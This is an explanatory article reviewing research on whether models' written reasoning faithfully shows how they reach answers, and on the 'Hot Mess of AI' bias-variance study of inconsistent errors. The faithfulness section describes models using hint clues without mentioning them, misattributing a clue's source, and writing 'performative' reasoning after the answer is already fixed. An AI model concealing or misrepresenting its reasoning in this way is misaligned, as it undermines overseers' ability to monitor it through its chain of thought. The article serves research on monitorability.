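METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this with clues of varying difficulty in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems they could not solve, each with a clue to the answer. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Some clues were too hard for the models to solve without writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed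 its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

This standard is looser than the one in the hint test. In METR's example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and a model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful in the relaxed sense because the model wrote out the calculation, although it misattributed the source. Under the strict standard, the models were unreliable even with difficult clues. METR had to use an unusual prompt to make the models follow the clues, and that prompt may have led them to mention the clues more often.

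Dhoot's results with harder hints support the reply. One hint gave the answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and points to C. Models gave the hinted answer without showing the decoding at most 5 percentage points more often than they gave the same answer with no hint. They may have needed to write out the decoding to use such hints, or they may just have ignored hints that took effort.

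But models can't be showing their work only because they need to write to decode the hint. In a further experiment, Dhoot included hints that some models could decode without writing, and those models still mentioned the hint in more than 70% of the cases where they followed it. For example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could decode (381 × 350) mod 4 without writing. This takes little calculation, because the two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 2 when divided by 4, and multiplying those remainders gives the answer.

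In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared easy and hard questions without using hints. They trained a probe to predict a model's final answer from its internal state, and asked a second model to infer the answer from the text written so far. On general knowledge questions, the probe could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the predictions of the probe and the second model improved together. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same contrast, but less clearly.

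When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence before the first step. On a question about Python 3, the model initially favoured an answer based on Python 2, then pointed out the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning like that in the "New World Order" example performative, though some of it may have been genuine checking that confirmed the first answer.

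Even on hard problems, a reader may not be able to tell which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives an example from competition geometry in which two self-checking steps look equally important but are not. It also finds that the gains from larger models and from written reasoning come mainly from the model already leaning strongly towards an answer before the first step. Barez and colleagues report that meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, can improve performance on some tasks. A model may therefore need the extra tokens but not their content.

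Which tasks are easy or hard for a model also changes as models improve. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that, according to OpenAI, the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". A newer model may not need to write out its steps for a problem that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could solve only by doing so.

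## Errors that differ from one attempt to the next

People usually ask a model a question once, and a single wrong answer doesn't show whether the model would make the same mistake again. When researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, chosen as an extreme example, it switched between options A and B on almost every attempt. A model with a firm misconception would give the same wrong answer every time.

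In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked which kind of failure dominates and whether this changes with longer reasoning and larger models. They did the research in summer 2025 as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

### Bias and variance

The study splits a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias² is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how far the individual attempts scatter around that average. Then

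error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake on every attempt. The closer the score is to 1, the more of the error comes from differences between attempts.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. We can write A as (1, 0, 0, 0) and B as (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared error of answering B is the sum of the squared differences, 1 + 1 = 2. If a model always answers B, its average answer is also B, so its whole error of 2 is bias.

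A model that picks at random is wrong three quarters of the time, so its error is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Its average answer is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which gives

bias² = (1 − ¼)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75

variance = 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75

Half of its error is variance. The table adds two models that waver between A and B.

| The model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
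| Random | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A 8 times in 9, otherwise B | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| B 8 times in 9, otherwise A | 1.78 | 1.58 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The two models whose answers vary do so equally, each departing from its usual answer once in nine attempts. But the one that is usually right has an error-incoherence of 0.89, because it has little error apart from this variation. When a model's answers to a question are split between the correct one and a single wrong one, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy.

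### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family. The questions covered graduate-level science, general knowledge and safety, such as whether the model would resist being changed. Some were coding tasks, graded by unit tests (small automatic checks). For a set of questions, the researchers divided the total variance by the total error.

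On every kind of task, the models made less consistent errors as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding.

Models tend to reason longer about harder problems, so difficulty could have explained the result. To rule this out, the researchers split the attempts at each science question at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. Splitting the coding attempts by number of actions gave a similar result.

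The LessWrong post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers another explanation. A question may have short plausible arguments for only one or two of its options, but long ones for several. The link between longer reasoning and inconsistency would then come from the questions, and we would learn little about the models from it. This could be true. If it is, an unusually long attempt would still be a warning that another attempt might go wrong differently, but it would no longer follow that reasoning for longer makes a model inconsistent.

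Another experiment in the study counts against that conclusion. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused the inconsistency, error-incoherence should have risen. Long reasoning is probably more often a sign of uncertainty in the model than the cause of its varying answers.

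In the coding tasks, a unit test records only a pass or a fail, so error-incoherence on a single test is the share of runs that pass it. Two runs that fail because of different bugs count as making the same error. The results therefore show how unpredictably an agent succeeds, but not whether it fails in the same way each time.

The measure also can't show why attempts differ. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes between forgetting something read earlier, never looking for needed information, and making a bad choice despite having the information. It proposes rerunning failed attempts with the forgotten information repeated just before the decision, or with a prompt to ask for more information. The author expects forgetting to be the main cause but has no data. The proposal suits long coding sessions better than multiple-choice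 questions, where the model has little to forget except its own reasoning.

### Do larger models fail more consistently?

The effect of model size was mixed. On general-knowledge questions that took little reasoning, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the questions that took the most reasoning, they had higher error-incoherence, because their bias and variance both fell but variance fell more slowly. Error-incoherence also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models.

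The researchers also trained tiny models, with at most about 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The study also draws on an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

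LessWrong user RobertM objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that in most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. For Gemma 3 on general knowledge, it rose in only one of five question groups, and only slightly. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that two of the three settings show a robust increase. But those two are the survey and the tiny models, and the results from real language models are mixed. Sohl-Dickstein's more modest claim, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent, is easier to defend.

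Even the increase on hard questions may come from how the score works. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the data from the three open model families. The study's main results use a logarithmic measure of error instead of the squared one. With that measure, a model that is right eight times in nine scores 1.0, and one that gives the same wrong answer eight times in nine scores 0.125. A more accurate model can therefore score higher even if it changes its answer less often.

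Graham and colleagues then tried four other measures, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often an attempt differs from the model's most common answer. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, and on the science questions, all four were lower for the largest model in every family than for the smallest. So the larger models changed their answers less. In some families variation made up a larger share of the error that remained, but the drop in variation is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a single answer.

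This criticism weakens the finding about longer reasoning much less. The longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate, so the score's tendency to rise with accuracy can't easily explain the gap in their scores.

### Combining several attempts

If errors vary, averaging several attempts should cancel some of them out. In one study, researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same.

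For the model that picks at random, averaging ten attempts would reduce the variance from 0.75 to 0.075 and the total error from 1.5 to 0.825. Error-incoherence would fall from 0.5 to 0.09. However many attempts we averaged, the error could not fall below the bias² of 0.75, because the average would approach an even split among the possible answers.

Taking the most common answer has a similar limit. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 8/9 and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. If its attempts are independent, the majority of three is correct with probability

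(8/9)³ + 3 × (8/9)² × (1/9) ≈ 0.97

which is better than the 0.89 for a single attempt. If the model is right only once in nine attempts, the same method lowers its accuracy from 11% to 3%. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between repeated answers, has the same blind spot for consistent errors.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that combining attempts is also impractical for many agent tasks because some actions are irreversible. For example, an agent can compare ten drafts of an email before sending one, but it can't undo the email once it is sent.

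### Inconsistent or incoherent?

People ordinarily call someone incoherent if they contradict themselves or work against their own aims. Error-incoherence is narrower, and it also differs from contradictions between related judgments, such as probabilities that don't add up. RobertM pointed out, and Sohl-Dickstein agreed, that a broken model which gives the same answer to everything would count as extremely coherent.

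RobertM's other example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It is almost never wrong, but its error-incoherence is close to 1 because nearly all of its error is variance. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be good news, because the model's rare failures would not consistently serve a wrong goal. Both points are fair, since the score describes the kind of error a model makes but not how much.

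In the same discussion, another co-author accepted that the word "coherence" had confused readers, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The abstract of the conference version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the word "incoherence", which the researchers later changed to "error-incoherence". They also revised the accompanying blog post.

The dispute matters for safety because the researchers suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. The co-author conceded that some of the writing had overstated these implications, especially for AI far more capable than people. The experiments needed questions with a known correct answer, so they provide only weak evidence about a model's goals, as the revised post acknowledges.

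Answers can also vary without being incoherent. Graham and colleagues say this can happen when the question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. In earlier experiments, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and their choices varied. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. Sonnet 4 may have switched between A and B for a similar reason, since that question also forced a choice.

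### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the study on models released in 2026, but three other tests give some idea of how newer models behave.

Graham and colleagues looked for contradictions instead of errors. They wrote 175 unambiguous questions where getting the answer right matters, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 grouped the answers into incompatible positions. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the groups, which is 0 if all 20 answers are compatible.

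The average entropy for 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, was 0.06. One stray answer among 20 gives an entropy of 0.20, so this average is the same as if the models gave one stray answer on about three questions in ten and none on the rest. A version of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained to write insecure code scored 0.89. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 always gave the same one. The extra training also made it worse at school arithmetic, so some of the inconsistency may come from general damage to the model.

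The ordinary models' low scores are less surprising given that, as Graham and colleagues acknowledge, many of the questions concern matters on which developers train their models to take a fixed position. A model could give the same advice about drinking and driving every time and still give different answers to a hard chemistry problem from one attempt to the next.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. If p is the share of successful attempts, then

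consistency = (2p − 1)²

A model scores 1 for consistency if it succeeds on all five attempts or fails all five, and 0.36 if it succeeds on four. Consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness where the software allowed it. The newest models were not reliably better on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but some of the smaller models may have been consistent only because they kept failing.

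Unlike Hägele and colleagues, Rabanser and colleagues found no common pattern as assistant tasks got harder. Some models became less consistent, and others became more consistent. Their score also does not show whether two failed attempts went wrong in the same way.

*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) did compare the wrong answers themselves. It tested models on following paths in images, where each answer was a sequence of eight colours. When two attempts at the same image both failed, the rate at which they gave exactly the same wrong sequence ranged from 42% for Kimi-K3 to 74% for GLM-4.6V, with GPT-5.4 at 47% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 60%. With so many possible sequences, such matches would almost never happen by chance, so the models have many stable misreadings on this task. Asking again about such an image would often return the same wrong answer.
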